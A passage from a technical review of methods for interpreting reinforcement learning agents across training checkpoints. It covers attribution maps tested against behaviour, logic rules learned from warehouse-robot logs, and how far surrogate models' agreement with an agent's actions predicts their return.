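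The sample is also small, with only one agent at each level and all of them playing the same game. The four success rates, each measured over 100 matches, are clearly different, but agents trained for the same length of time from different random seeds might respond to ghosts and food in a different order. Distinguishing a stage of learning from the quirks of one agent would require several seeds, with checkpoints saved throughout each run.

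A fair comparison also needs fixed test states, especially for scared ghosts, which appear only after Pac-Man eats a power pellet. The reachability formula is also questionable because it measures distance in horizontal and vertical steps and ignores walls, so food just behind a wall counts as close even if the route to it is long. Chen and colleagues describe their formulas as intuitive and not necessarily the best. They plotted agreement over many cutoffs, which guards against a badly chosen cutoff but not against a bad measure of distance.

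Finally, the method needs access to the network, not just recordings of play. Occlusion can be done without the weights, but it requires running each checkpoint on edited observations and reading its output for every action.

### Checking attributions against behaviour

Researchers had often drawn untested conclusions from attribution maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

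Atrey and colleagues' best-known example is from Breakout. Agents often knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it, and attribution maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims for it. The researchers reflected the brick pattern in an editable version of the game, which moved the tunnel to the other side. The highlighting did not follow the tunnel, even when they reflected the ball and paddle too. They concluded that the maps are useful for suggesting explanations but do not establish them.

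They recommend making claims that an experiment could refute. Each claim should link a highlighted feature to something the agent has learned and to a specific behaviour, so that an experimenter can test it by changing the game. For the Pac-Man agents, the claim would be that ghosts are important because the agent has learned to recognise them and moves away. An experimenter could move a ghost from one side of Pac-Man to the other and see whether the agent turns round. Running this test at every checkpoint would show when ghost avoidance began far more convincingly than an agreement score could.

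Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined attributions with tests of this kind and found that the two often matched. They added up attribution scores over whole objects, such as the ball or the bricks, on a fixed set of observations. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total in two value-based methods, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a range of possible returns. The share was about 20% in two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the value-based agents lost nearly all their game score, while the policy-gradient agents were barely affected. Changing the wall or the score display, which had received little attribution, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The study used ten agents of each type, and three other attribution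 methods also showed that the value-based agents relied heavily on the bricks.

Another test used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In 100 controlled trials per agent, the agent could reach either ball but not both, and agents mostly went for the one with the higher attribution score. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the preference.

These experiments support using attributions to find which objects an agent depends on, but they provide less support for explanations of why it depends on them. An agent can fail when the bricks change colour because its strategy involves the bricks, or because its network has never seen that colour and produces meaningless outputs. Beylier and colleagues also had to define the objects in advance, and note that such labels can miss relations like distance and speed. A Pac-Man agent that responds to the gap between two ghosts would pose the same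 problem for action reconstruction, which treats each ghost's influence on the action separately.

Researchers also disagree about which attribution method to trust. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) argues that perturbation methods, which did best for Chen and colleagues, are not faithful to the agent's decisions. It proposes training a model to find a mask over the observation that changes the policy's output as little as possible. The two positions are compatible, since occlusion can beat gradients and still do worse than a learned mask. Occlusion can also underrate features that substitute for each other, a problem that masks may avoid. If either of two pieces of food would be enough to draw the agent west, removing one changes little, so both get low scores.

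*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Nobody knows a trained agent's true inner workings, so a surrogate that matches its actions has only matched another black box. This is a serious problem for claims about what the agent has learned, because models that use different features can make the same predictions, but it matters less for predicting what the agent will do, where its actual actions are the right standard. If food and ghosts each predict the same move in most test states, a surrogate based on either will score well, and only states where they predict different moves can separate the two explanations.

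Maier and colleagues have built a copy of the Atari console that gradients can flow through, so attribution methods can be tested on it against a known answer. It reproduces the original emulator's memory and screen exactly on 64 games, and so far they have demonstrated it on the path from joystick to screen. A method that fails on the console would be hard to trust on an agent, but even a successful one would still need behavioural tests, because the agent's network, unlike the console's program, is not fully known.

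## Learning readable rules from the agent's actions at each checkpoint

Action reconstruction works only if researchers can run the network on edited observations. If they have only a log of what the agent observed and did, they can look for short rules that reproduce its actions, such as "turn right when carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point is to the east". Fitting new rules at every checkpoint produces a series of descriptions that people can read and programs can compare.

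A group at the University of Verona has developed this approach. In *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration*, Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025) fitted rules to each batch of a simple Pac-Man agent's experience. They also used the rules to steer the agent's exploration, making moves that followed the rules more likely, so any good match between rules and behaviour was partly a result of this steering. In July 2026 the group published a version in which the rules only describe the agent, along with four measures for tracking the rules through training.

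### From a log to a set of rules

A hand-written program first translates each observation into named facts. For a warehouse robot, the facts are what it is carrying (nothing, a requested shelf or some other shelf) and the direction and distance of any requested shelf, delivery point or other robot within three cells. Each logged step then becomes an example consisting of the facts, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take.

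The next step is inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. The rules have the form

action ← condition 1 and condition 2 and …

and a rule allows its action in every state where all its conditions hold. A condition can require a fact to be present and set a limit on a distance. The Verona group uses a program called ILASP, which looks for the shortest rules that fit. *Inductive general game playing* (2019) notes that, unlike many similar programs, ILASP guarantees an optimal solution, with "optimal" defined by length.

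Ideally, the rules would allow the action the agent took in every example, and no other. Real logs rarely permit this. Two observations can translate into the same facts and still lead to different actions, and then no set of rules can reproduce both. ILASP reports how many examples the rules fail to cover, which is crucial when the log comes from a random process, as Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time*, point out. In the Pac-Man study, the learning program minimised

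length of the rules + penalties for the examples they fail to reproduce

If the penalty for each failure were 1, a rule with four parts would be worth adding only if it fixed at least five examples. An action the agent rarely takes could therefore end up without a rule.

The rules also depend on which runs they are learned from. For the macro-action study, Veronese and colleagues kept only runs with above-average returns, because they wanted good advice for a planning program. Anyone tracking an agent should keep the bad runs as well, since the agent's failures are part of its behaviour.

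One rule learned from a trained warehouse robot is

turn right ← carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point at least one cell to the east

The facts do not include which way the robot is facing, so the rule makes sense only if "north" means straight ahead. In that case, the turn points the robot towards the delivery point. Another rule from the same robot allows a move forward whenever the robot is carrying an unrequested shelf and another robot is in view to the west. This rule is easy to read but harder to justify, because it looks more like a coincidence in the log than a reason to move.

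### Measuring and comparing the rules

The activation rate measures how much of the agent's behaviour the rules reproduce. For a single rule it is

activation rate = (steps on which the agent takes the rule's action and the rule allows it) / (steps on which the agent takes that action)

An action's activation rate is the fraction of the steps where the agent takes that action in which at least one rule allows it. If a robot loads a shelf on 50 steps and its rules allow loading on 36 of them, the activation rate for loading is 72%.

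Feature coverage measures how prominent a feature is in the rules:

feature coverage = (conditions that use the feature) / (all conditions in the rules)

The published rules for one trained warehouse robot contain 24 conditions, leaving aside the distance limits. Ten (42%) concern what the robot is carrying, eight (33%) concern requested shelves, three (12.5%) concern other robots and three (12.5%) concern delivery points. This measure of coverage counts only mentions, so a feature in a rule that applies on every step gets the same weight as a feature in a rule that applies once.

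The other two measures compare two sets of rules. Syntactic distance compares their wording. Write B₁(a) for the set of condition lists attached to action a in the first set of rules, and B₂(a) for the same in the second:

syntactic distance for a = 1 − |B₁(a) ∩ B₂(a)| / |B₁(a) ∪ B₂(a)|

The fraction is the number of lists the two have in common divided by the number that appear in either. The overall distance is the average over actions.

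Semantic distance compares what the rules allow in the same state. If A₁(s) and A₂(s) are the sets of actions they allow in state s, then

semantic distance in s = 1 − |A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s)| / |A₁(s) ∪ A₂(s)|

averaged over a set of test states. It is 0 if the rules always allow the same actions and 1 if they never have an allowed action in common. If neither set allows any action in a state, the fraction becomes 0/0, and the definition does not cover this case. Counting it as agreement would make two sets of rules look similar just because both leave most states out.

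### New wording, same behaviour

Suppose a warehouse robot behaves identically at checkpoints A and B, as in this invented example.

| State | Carrying | Requested shelf | Delivery point in view | Action at both checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0 cells away | no | load |
| 2 | nothing | 1 cell away | no | forward |
| 3 | nothing | 3 cells away | no | forward |
| 4 | a shelf | none in view | yes | forward |
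| 5 | a shelf | 0 cells away | yes | forward |

The log from A contains all five states, while the log from B happens to lack state 5. The learning program might then find these rules:

| Action | Conditions at A | Conditions at B |
|---|---|---|
| load | carrying nothing, and a requested shelf 0 cells away | a requested shelf 0 cells away |
| forward | a requested shelf at least 1 cell away | a requested shelf at least 1 cell away |
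| forward | carrying a shelf | a delivery point in view |

At A, the loading rule needs the condition "carrying nothing" to rule out loading in state 5. The log from B contains no such state, so the shorter rule is enough. In the last row, the two conditions are equally short and fit equally well, so they differ only because the program broke the tie differently at A and B.

The loading rules share no condition lists, so their syntactic distance is 1. The rules for moving forward share one list out of three, so their distance is 0.67. The average of 0.83 looks like a major change, but the semantic distance on states 1 to 4 is 0.

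Adding state 5 to the test raises the average semantic distance to 0.1. In that state, the rules from A allow only moving forward, while those from B also allow loading, so the distance is 0.5, which is then averaged over all five states. The robot would do the same thing at both checkpoints. Semantic distance compares two descriptions of the agent, so it can be above zero even when the agent's actions at the two checkpoints are identical.

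Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) warn in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* that surrogates produced by a random process can fail to represent the same policy consistently. One remedy is to measure how much the description varies when the model stays the same. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) did this outside reinforcement learning, by extracting ten decision trees for a diabetes-risk task and averaging the similarity of every pair. For an agent, researchers could collect several separate logs from one checkpoint and learn rules from each. The distances between these sets of rules would give a noise floor like the one for churn.

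### Two robots in a warehouse

The Verona group tested the measures on RWARE, a simulated warehouse where robots fetch requested shelves. Two robots shared an 11 × 10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which were requested at any time. A robot could move forward, turn left, turn right or load, and loading while carrying a shelf put the shelf down. The only reward was 1 for each requested shelf delivered. The robots learned with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, and the group repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

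The overall activation rate rose from about 8% at the start of training to almost 30%, and it levelled off before the return did. Almost all of the rise came from the load action, while the rates for moving and turning stayed nearly constant. The researchers explain that loading has one unmistakable effect, whereas a robot can often replace one movement with others, for instance by turning left three times instead of right once.

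That is plausible, but missing facts could also be responsible. The warehouse's state includes the robots' positions and headings, but the facts available to the rules do not. If the robots used this information to choose their routes, the rules could not have expressed those choices. That might also explain why the activation rate levelled off first. The robots may have kept improving their routes, which raised the return, after the rules had captured all they could about loading.

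Feature coverage changed in line with this account. Requested shelves became more prominent in the rules during training, especially in those for loading, while the share of conditions about delivery points fell from 25% to 20%. The researchers then altered the facts at random, for example by changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf", and recomputed the activation rate. The rate fell most when they altered what the robot was carrying or the requested shelves, and least when they altered the other robot's position. This shows which facts the rules depend on, but not whether the network depends on the same ones.

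The group also tested the final rules on logs from harder warehouses, including one with 80 shelves on a 20 × 10 grid. The activation rates fell, particularly in the larger warehouses, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. The loading rules therefore seem to apply beyond the layout the robots trained in.

### How much a 30% activation rate explains

The activation rate counts how often the rules allow the action the agent takes, and ignores how often they allow actions it does not take. A set of rules that allowed every action in every state would score a perfect 100%. A second measure is needed to catch this:

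precision = (steps on which the agent takes the rule's action and the rule allows it) / (all steps on which the rule allows it)

The rest of the rule's uses are false predictions. Suppose a robot loads on 50 of 1,000 steps, and compare three possible rules for loading:

| Load when … | Steps on which the rule allows loading | Robot loads on these steps | Activation rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
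| always | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| carrying nothing | 500 | 45 | 90% | 9% |
| carrying nothing and a requested shelf is in reach | 40 | 36 | 72% | 90% |

The third rule is by far the most informative and has the lowest activation rate.

ILASP's examples list the actions the agent did not take, which discourages rules that allow too many actions. But the program tolerates some failures, and the activation rate does not show whether the rules failed by allowing too few actions or too many. A stricter score would count only the steps on which the rules allow the agent's action and no other. One could compare that score directly with the action agreement of other surrogates.

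Even taken at face value, a rate of almost 30% is low. With four actions, the most common one must account for at least 25% of steps, so a single unconditional rule, such as "always move forward", could reach 25% or more. The learned rules may still be more useful, because they could be right nearly every time they apply, but the published rates are not enough to tell whether they are.

It is also unclear what the overall figure measures. The researchers write that one can compute it by adding the rates for the separate actions. With four actions, that total could reach 400%, and if the warehouse figure was computed this way, the average rate per action is only about 7%. If it is a share of all steps, the rules still miss about seven actions in ten.

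The rise for loading is better evidence than the overall level. Loose rules do not seem to explain the rise, because the published loading rules for one trained robot each have three conditions. If the robots had become less random in general as they learned, their movements should also have become easier to predict, but the rates for movement hardly changed. The robots probably began to load in more specific circumstances. Reporting precision at each checkpoint would make this conclusion much firmer.

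### When an activation rate falls to zero

The second experiment used Simple Adversary, a game with two defenders, one adversary and two landmarks. One landmark is the target, but only the defenders know which. The adversary earns reward for getting close to the target, and the defenders earn reward for staying near it while keeping the adversary away. The researchers averaged their measurements over five seeds.

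For the defenders, the activation rates of all four movements rose at a similar pace. For the adversary, the rates for moving up and down fell to zero partway through training. The researchers report that by then the adversary rarely moved vertically, and suggest that the defenders had learned to cover both landmarks, leaving it to go back and forth between them. They add that the landmarks often lie almost level with each other, which is puzzling because the game places them at random within a square.

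The rate for an action can be zero even if the agent still takes that action. The denominator is the number of times the agent takes it, so the rate can fall to zero because the few remaining cases follow no pattern or are too few to justify a rule. The published rules for one trained adversary still include one for moving up and another for moving down. The direct evidence that its strategy changed is that it rarely moved vertically, which counting its actions at each checkpoint would show without any rules.

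Randomly altering the facts reduced the activation rate only slightly in this game. The researchers take this to mean that all the features matter equally, but loose rules would have the same effect, since they still apply after many of the facts change. For example, one loose published rule for a defender allows a move down whenever the adversary is below it and within 10 units, and another allows a move left whenever the target is within 15 units to the left.

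### Comparing rules over time and between agents

The group used the two distances mainly to compare agents with each other. In the warehouse, the semantic distance between the two robots' rules fell during training for every action except turning right, while the syntactic distance barely fell. As in the invented example, differently worded rules could allow much the same behaviour. In the adversary game, the two defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as they differed from the adversary's, perhaps because each defender guarded a different landmark.

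These distances kept changing after the return had levelled off. The researchers interpret this as continued refinement of the policies, but policy churn or chance differences between logs could also cause it.

The group compared checkpoints with the final agent in detail only once, for a simulated car crossing an intersection. Rules from successive batches of 100 episodes slowly approached the final rules on both measures, and semantic distance fell more steadily. However, the researchers first describe this agent as a DQN and later as a simple tabular agent, which stores its value estimates in a table instead of a network. Until they clarify which it was, the result is a useful illustration but weak evidence about deep reinforcement learning.

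The rules also use only the current facts, so they cannot describe a habit such as "keep going east until you reach the rock". Veronese and colleagues addressed this in their macro-action study by learning separate conditions for starting an action and for continuing it. Their examples came from a planning program rather than a neural network, but the same kind of rule might capture more of the warehouse robots' movements. The July 2026 study lists rules that extend over time as future work.

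### Decision trees as an alternative

A decision tree can also provide readable rules. It applies a series of tests to the observation, such as whether a speed exceeds some value, and each path through the tests ends in a prediction. Researchers have occasionally relearned such trees as an agent improved. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes earlier work that rebuilt the tree from scratch each time, but in that work the tree was itself the policy, so there was no separate network to explain. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) does start from a trained network, but the successive trees it compares show the same policy at different stages of simplification, not at different points in training.

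Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, come closer to tracking an agent. They trained DQN agents on three small control tasks and saved each agent twice, both times after it reached the same target return. For balancing a pole on a cart, the checkpoints came after 1,200 and 2,200 episodes. They then fitted a separate tree, with a linear formula at the end of each path, to predict each checkpoint's Q values.

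They also added noise to the observations to test how robust each checkpoint was. In most cases, the tree's performance was closer to the agent's when the agent's policy was more robust, and the effect was significant in some conditions on two of the three puzzles. A more robust policy is presumably easier to imitate because the tree's small errors do less harm. If a surrogate fits a later checkpoint better than an earlier one, the agent may therefore have become more robust without changing its strategy.

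## Does agreement with the agent's actions track task success?

Researchers often judge a surrogate model by how frequently it chooses the same action as the agent, a score that many papers call fidelity. A high score may suggest that the surrogate has captured what makes the agent succeed.

The assumption that agreement tracks task success can mean several things. It can mean that a surrogate performs the task better the more often it agrees with the agent, that an agent becomes easier to predict as it learns to succeed, or that an improving agent increasingly agrees with an outside reference, such as skilled human players. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

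### What each disagreement costs

For a surrogate and its agent, the link between agreement and return has an exact form, the performance difference lemma. Write V(s) for the return the agent would collect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) for what it would collect if it took action a first and then went back to its own policy. Over an episode of T steps,

return(agent) − return(surrogate) = Σₜ E[V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, âₜ)]

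where sₜ is the state the surrogate has reached at step t, âₜ is the action it chooses there, and E is the average over many episodes. (In an episode of fixed length, V and Q also depend on how many steps remain.) Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove the lemma in terms of costs, which reverses the signs.

To see why it holds, suppose the surrogate plays the first few steps and the agent then takes over. The expected return is the agent's if the handover is immediate and the surrogate's if it never happens. Each time the handover moves one step later, the surrogate makes one more choice, and the expected return falls by V − Q for that choice. These falls add up to the whole difference between the two returns.

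When the surrogate picks the agent's own action, V and Q are equal and the step costs nothing. The lemma therefore reduces to

loss in return = T × d × c

where d is the share of steps on which the two disagree and c is the average cost of a disagreement. An agreement score measures only d. It often measures even that in the wrong place, because the lemma needs the states the surrogate reaches and researchers often use the states the agent reaches.

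The cost c can also be negative. If the agent is not optimal, some disagreements improve on its choices, so a surrogate can earn more reward than the agent it imitates.

The same formula applies to two checkpoints of one agent, with the earlier one treated as the agent and the later one as the surrogate. If the later checkpoint chooses a different action on 30% of steps and the return stays the same, the gains and losses from those changes must cancel out. Policy churn on a performance plateau fits this description. A few changed actions can also account for a sudden jump in the return if each matters a great deal.

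### The same agreement with different results

Suppose a robot has 20 steps to cross a building and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. At step 5 it passes a pillar, which is not a critical state because the robot can go around either side and still reach the exit. At step 12 it comes to a fork, which is a critical state because one path leads to the exit and the other to a locked door, with no time to turn back.

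Two surrogates each agree with the robot on 19 of the 20 steps of its route. The first differs from the robot only at the pillar, where it goes round the other side. V − Q is zero there, so the surrogate loses nothing. The second differs only at the fork, where it takes the wrong path. V − Q is 1 there, and the surrogate fails every time.

Random mistakes produce results in between:

| Where the surrogate disagrees | Agreement on the robot's route | Task success |
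|---|---|---|
| always at the pillar | 95% | 100% |
| at random on 5% of steps, with only the fork critical | 95% | 95% |
| at random on 5% of steps, with every step critical | 95% | 36% |
| always at the fork | 95% | 0% |

The 36% is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, the chance of making no mistake at all.

The surrogate that agrees with the agent more often can even be the one that performs worse. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy always goes left and another always goes right. As the episodes get longer, the left-going policy disagrees with the agent on a shrinking share of steps but still receives no reward. The right-going policy keeps disagreeing on a substantial share of steps, yet comes within one point of the best possible return.

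### How one mistake leads to others

The robot's route has a fixed length, but small errors become more dangerous as tasks get longer. One wrong move can put a surrogate in a state the agent never visits. The surrogate has no training examples from that state, and its agreement score doesn't measure what it will do next.

This problem is well known in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying someone else's actions. Suppose that each step earns a reward of 1, that the surrogate makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of the agent's usual path, and that it earns nothing from its first mistake onwards. The chance of a mistake by step t is at most tε, so the expected loss is at most

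ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

This bound grows with the square of the episode's length. If the surrogate could recover at once, each mistake would cost only one reward, and the expected loss would be εT. With an error rate of 1%, the exact losses are:

| Steps in the episode | Loss if the surrogate recovers at once | Loss if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 (1% of the return) | 2.0 (10%) |
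| 40 | 0.4 (1%) | 7.2 (18%) |
| 200 | 2.0 (1%) | 114.3 (57%) |

Doubling the episode from 20 to 40 steps doubles the loss in the middle column and nearly quadruples it in the last. The loss grows more slowly in very long episodes, because the surrogate can't lose more than the whole return. In every row, the surrogate agrees with the agent on 99% of the states along the agent's path. A fidelity of 99% therefore means little unless we also know how long the task is and have some idea of whether the surrogate can recover from mistakes.

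### Surrogates scored on both measures

Two papers from 2026 report both how closely surrogates match an agent and how well they perform in its place. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents with DQN, PPO and A2C on two Atari games and a lunar-landing task. They recorded the states each agent visited and the actions it took, then fitted three simple surrogates to this data: a decision tree, logistic regression and linear regression. They then let each surrogate play by itself and compared its return with the agent's.

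In the Atari games, the decision trees earned about as much as the DQN and PPO agents they copied. In RoadRunner, for instance, they kept 98.9% and 102.7% of the return. The results for lunar landing varied far more:

| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

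The tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78.0% of states but earned less than half the agent's return. Logistic regression agreed with the agent less often, in 73.0% of states, and earned almost twice the agent's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity (agreement with the agent's actions) a secondary one.

That makes sense if the goal is to replace the agent with a simpler controller, but it is less convincing if the goal is to understand the agent, because a surrogate that lands twice as well as a mediocre agent misrepresents it. A faithful surrogate should fail where the agent fails, so its return should be close to the agent's rather than as high as possible. By that standard, neither model describes the DQN agent well.

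Expressing a surrogate's score as a percentage of the agent's can also mislead, because lunar-landing scores can fall below zero. Suppose an agent scores 50, a surrogate scores 99 and a policy that acts at random scores −200. The surrogate's score is 198% of the agent's. But the surrogate scores 299 points more than the random policy and the agent scores 250 more, a ratio of about 120%.

Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities and rounds its prediction to the nearest whole number. In the lunar lander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. When left and right are both plausible, the model can therefore predict 2 and fire the main engine, which may be the worst choice of the three.

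Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, studied agents with continuous actions and measured fidelity by the average squared difference between the surrogate's action and the agent's. They compared four kinds of surrogate on nine control tasks. Their own method, ORCAID, divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula to the agent's actions in each. Cubist attaches linear formulas to rules, RuleFit uses rules as inputs to one overall formula, and an ordinary decision tree gives one fixed action per region. Each result is the average of nine runs, from three agents and three surrogates per agent.

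The table gives the error (in thousandths) and the share of the agent's return for four of the tasks. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 51, 89% | 56, 17% | 46, 86% | 77, 85% |
| Double pendulum | 12, 103% | 42, 5% | 12, 69% | 43, 7% |
| Lunar lander | 71, 90% | 102, 39% | 64, 88% | 100, 79% |
| Swimmer | 59, 90% | 58, 95% | 36, 101% | 65, 87% |

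For the hopper, RuleFit had a much larger error than the decision tree but kept five times as much of the return. For the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error, but Cubist lost about a third of the return. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small deviations can add up over time and lead the surrogate along a different path.

Although a given error did not guarantee a given return, choosing the surrogate with the lowest error would have worked reasonably well across the nine tasks. In six of them, the surrogate with the lowest error, or one of two that tied, also kept the most return. In the other three, it came within three percentage points of the best.

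Their results for surrogates of different sizes show that a smaller error need not mean a higher return. For the double pendulum, growing the decision tree from two levels to 14 cut its error in matching the agent from 112 to 42, but raised its share of the agent's return only from 3% to 5%, and the larger tree still couldn't keep the pendulum up. On the single pendulum, a Cubist model with one rule had an error of 17 and kept 101% of the return, while a model with two rules had an error of 12 and kept only 63%, though the results on this task varied a lot between runs.

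### Whether successful agents are easier to predict

The performance difference lemma compares a surrogate with its own agent, so it gives no reason to expect a good agent to be more predictable than a bad one. An agent that always presses the same button is perfectly predictable whatever its score. Qian and colleagues' A2C agents did this in both Atari games, so the decision tree for each consisted of a single prediction and matched every action. The researchers rightly treat these results as uninformative.

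Predictability can also rise for reasons unrelated to success. If a stochastic agent chooses its most likely action with probability 0.6 in every state, no model can predict more than 60% of its actions on average. This limit rises as training makes the agent choose its most likely action more often, even if its strategy is poor.

Learning can also make an agent harder to predict. An agent might at first head for the nearest reward, then learn to skip it when a larger one is further away. The rule "go to the nearest reward" would then match fewer of its actions as its return rose. A more complex surrogate might still predict the new behaviour, so whether agreement tracks task success depends on the surrogate as well as the agent.

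There is little evidence on whether agreement tracks task success. In the Pac-Man study, agreement based on ghosts was already high for an agent that never won, and the warehouse robots' activation rate levelled off before their return did. In lunar landing, Qian and colleagues' decision tree kept a larger share of the return for the PPO agent than for the A2C and DQN agents, which they describe as weaker. But each agent was trained with a different algorithm, and logistic regression does not show the same pattern.

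A direct test would fit the same type of surrogate, with the same amount of data, to many checkpoints from several training runs. Agents from different random seeds could then be compared after the same amount of training to see whether the more successful ones were also more predictable. Comparing checkpoints within one run would not be enough, because anything that rises during training will appear to track success.

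### Human moves and recorded driving

An agent can play better than another while agreeing less with human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports an example from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that learned entirely by playing against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. This network remained better at predicting the moves of human professionals, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train.

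The self-taught network became better at predicting professional moves as it learned, then levelled off below the other network, so agreement with humans rose with skill for a while and then stopped being a useful guide to it. The prediction scores and match results also measured slightly different things, because the researchers tested predictions with the network alone but played matches with the network and a search through possible continuations.

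If the agent is a human player, a program that always chooses the human's move earns the same return as the human. By the performance difference lemma, the program can do better only by disagreeing in states where another move has a higher value. While the program is weak, most of its disagreements with an expert are mistakes. Once it is stronger than the expert, many of them are improvements, so a fall in agreement could mean that the program is getting worse or that it has found better moves.

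Researchers have documented the same difficulty for longer in self-driving. Testing a driving model on the road is expensive and potentially dangerous, so developers often use offline evaluation, which compares the model's predictions with what a human driver did in recorded data. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared offline scores with how well the models drove. They found that prediction error did not necessarily correlate with driving quality, and that two models with identical error could drive very differently. Choosing the validation data and error measure carefully improved the correlation considerably.

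This fits the lemma. A recording of ordinary driving may consist mostly of moments when a small steering error does no harm. It also contains only situations the recorded driver got into, and few of these show how to recover from a mistake a model might make. Seven years later, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argued that it was still unclear how well offline scores reflect performance on the road, and that researchers had rarely studied the link outside simple settings. It proposed another offline measure to narrow the gap.

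Codevilla and colleagues tested models that learned by imitating recorded driving, not by trial and error, so their study does not follow a reinforcement learning agent through training. It does show that prediction error can be a poor measure of task success outside small games, and for models that are not surrogates of neural networks.

### Matching rewards instead of actions

If return is what matters, a surrogate or an explanation could aim to reproduce the agent's rewards and let the actions differ, as *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues. For example, a car steering left by 0.12 and one steering left by 0.15 may both avoid the same collision. In that case, matching the exact angle adds detail that has nothing to do with the agent's success. An agent may also take the same action for different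 reasons, such as moving a paddle right to catch one ball or to avoid another.

Their method trains a second network to produce a mask, which gives every part of the image a weight between 0 and 1. The original agent then chooses an action from the masked image. Training rewards the mask when this action earns the same reward as the agent's action on the full image:

score = −distance(reward from the full image, reward from the masked image) − α × size of the mask

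The last term keeps the mask small, and α sets its weight. The game's reward is not differentiable, so the researchers train the mask with reinforcement learning.

On three Atari games, a mask trained to reproduce the agent's actions preserved the return about as well as the reward-based mask. When the agent saw only the masked image, its average score over five seeds was 2,755 with the action-based mask and 2,802 with the reward-based one in Enduro, 2,357 and 2,561 in Seaquest, and 740 and 738 in Space Invaders.

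The two approaches differed more in what they highlighted. In Duckietown, a driving simulator, the action-based mask covered both white edge lines and the yellow centre line, while the reward-based mask usually covered only the right-hand white line. When Yang and colleagues removed the lines one at a time, the agent drove about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left white line and much worse without the right one.

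The researchers also trained a new agent on roads with no yellow line. When they showed this agent the line, the action-based mask still highlighted it. To test whether the training method was responsible, they used reinforcement learning to train a mask that matched actions, and it highlighted the line too. They conclude that the goal of matching actions causes the extra highlighting. The line seems to help reproduce the exact steering angle, since adding more yellow lines brought the masked agent's actions closer to the original actions.

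The removal test is good evidence that the agent can drive without the yellow line. The test with the new agent is weaker because Yang and colleagues assume that an agent trained without the line cannot be using it. A network can react to something it has never seen, as the Breakout agents did when the bricks changed colour. If the line alters the steering angle, an action-based mask should include it, even though the change does not affect the reward.

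Matching rewards also has a serious drawback for tracking behaviour, because it could miss a switch between two strategies that succeed equally well and so earn the same rewards. It also works less well when rewards are delayed, as in a maze, where most single steps earn nothing whatever the agent does. Yang and colleagues offer a version that adds up the rewards over several steps (ten in their example), but this helps only if the consequences arrive within that time. They accept that matching actions is better for predicting what the agent will do, and suggest using the two approaches together.

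### Making agreement a better guide

The lemma suggests improving an agreement score by measuring it on the states the surrogate reaches and giving more weight to states where a wrong action greatly reduces the return.

The DAgger algorithm (short for "dataset aggregation") chooses training states by running the surrogate and recording the states it reaches. It labels each state with the action the agent would have taken there, adds these examples to the training data, refits the surrogate and repeats the process. The surrogate is therefore trained on examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

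Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured what this step contributes by leaving it out. On the swimmer task, a two-level ORCAID model kept 90% of the agent's return with the step and 72% without it. An extra level raised these figures only to 92% and 73%. On the pendulum task, leaving the step out made no difference. The gain therefore depends on the task, and two tasks are too few to predict where it will be large.

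Letting a poor surrogate control a real machine may be unsafe. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) instead added random noise to the agent's own actions while it balanced a pole. This pushed the agent close to failure, so the recordings showed how it recovered. Al-Tamari and Kadour didn't test how much the noise helped by itself.

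Even with the right states, a surrogate can fail at the few that matter most. DAgger's guarantee is that the loss in return is at most about

u × T × ε

where ε is the surrogate's error rate during training and u is the most that a single wrong action can cost. If one mistake can forfeit all the remaining rewards, u is itself proportional to T, and the bound again grows with the square of the length. Bastani and colleagues therefore weight each state by what is at stake in it:

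stakes(s) = V(s) − lowest Q value of any action in s

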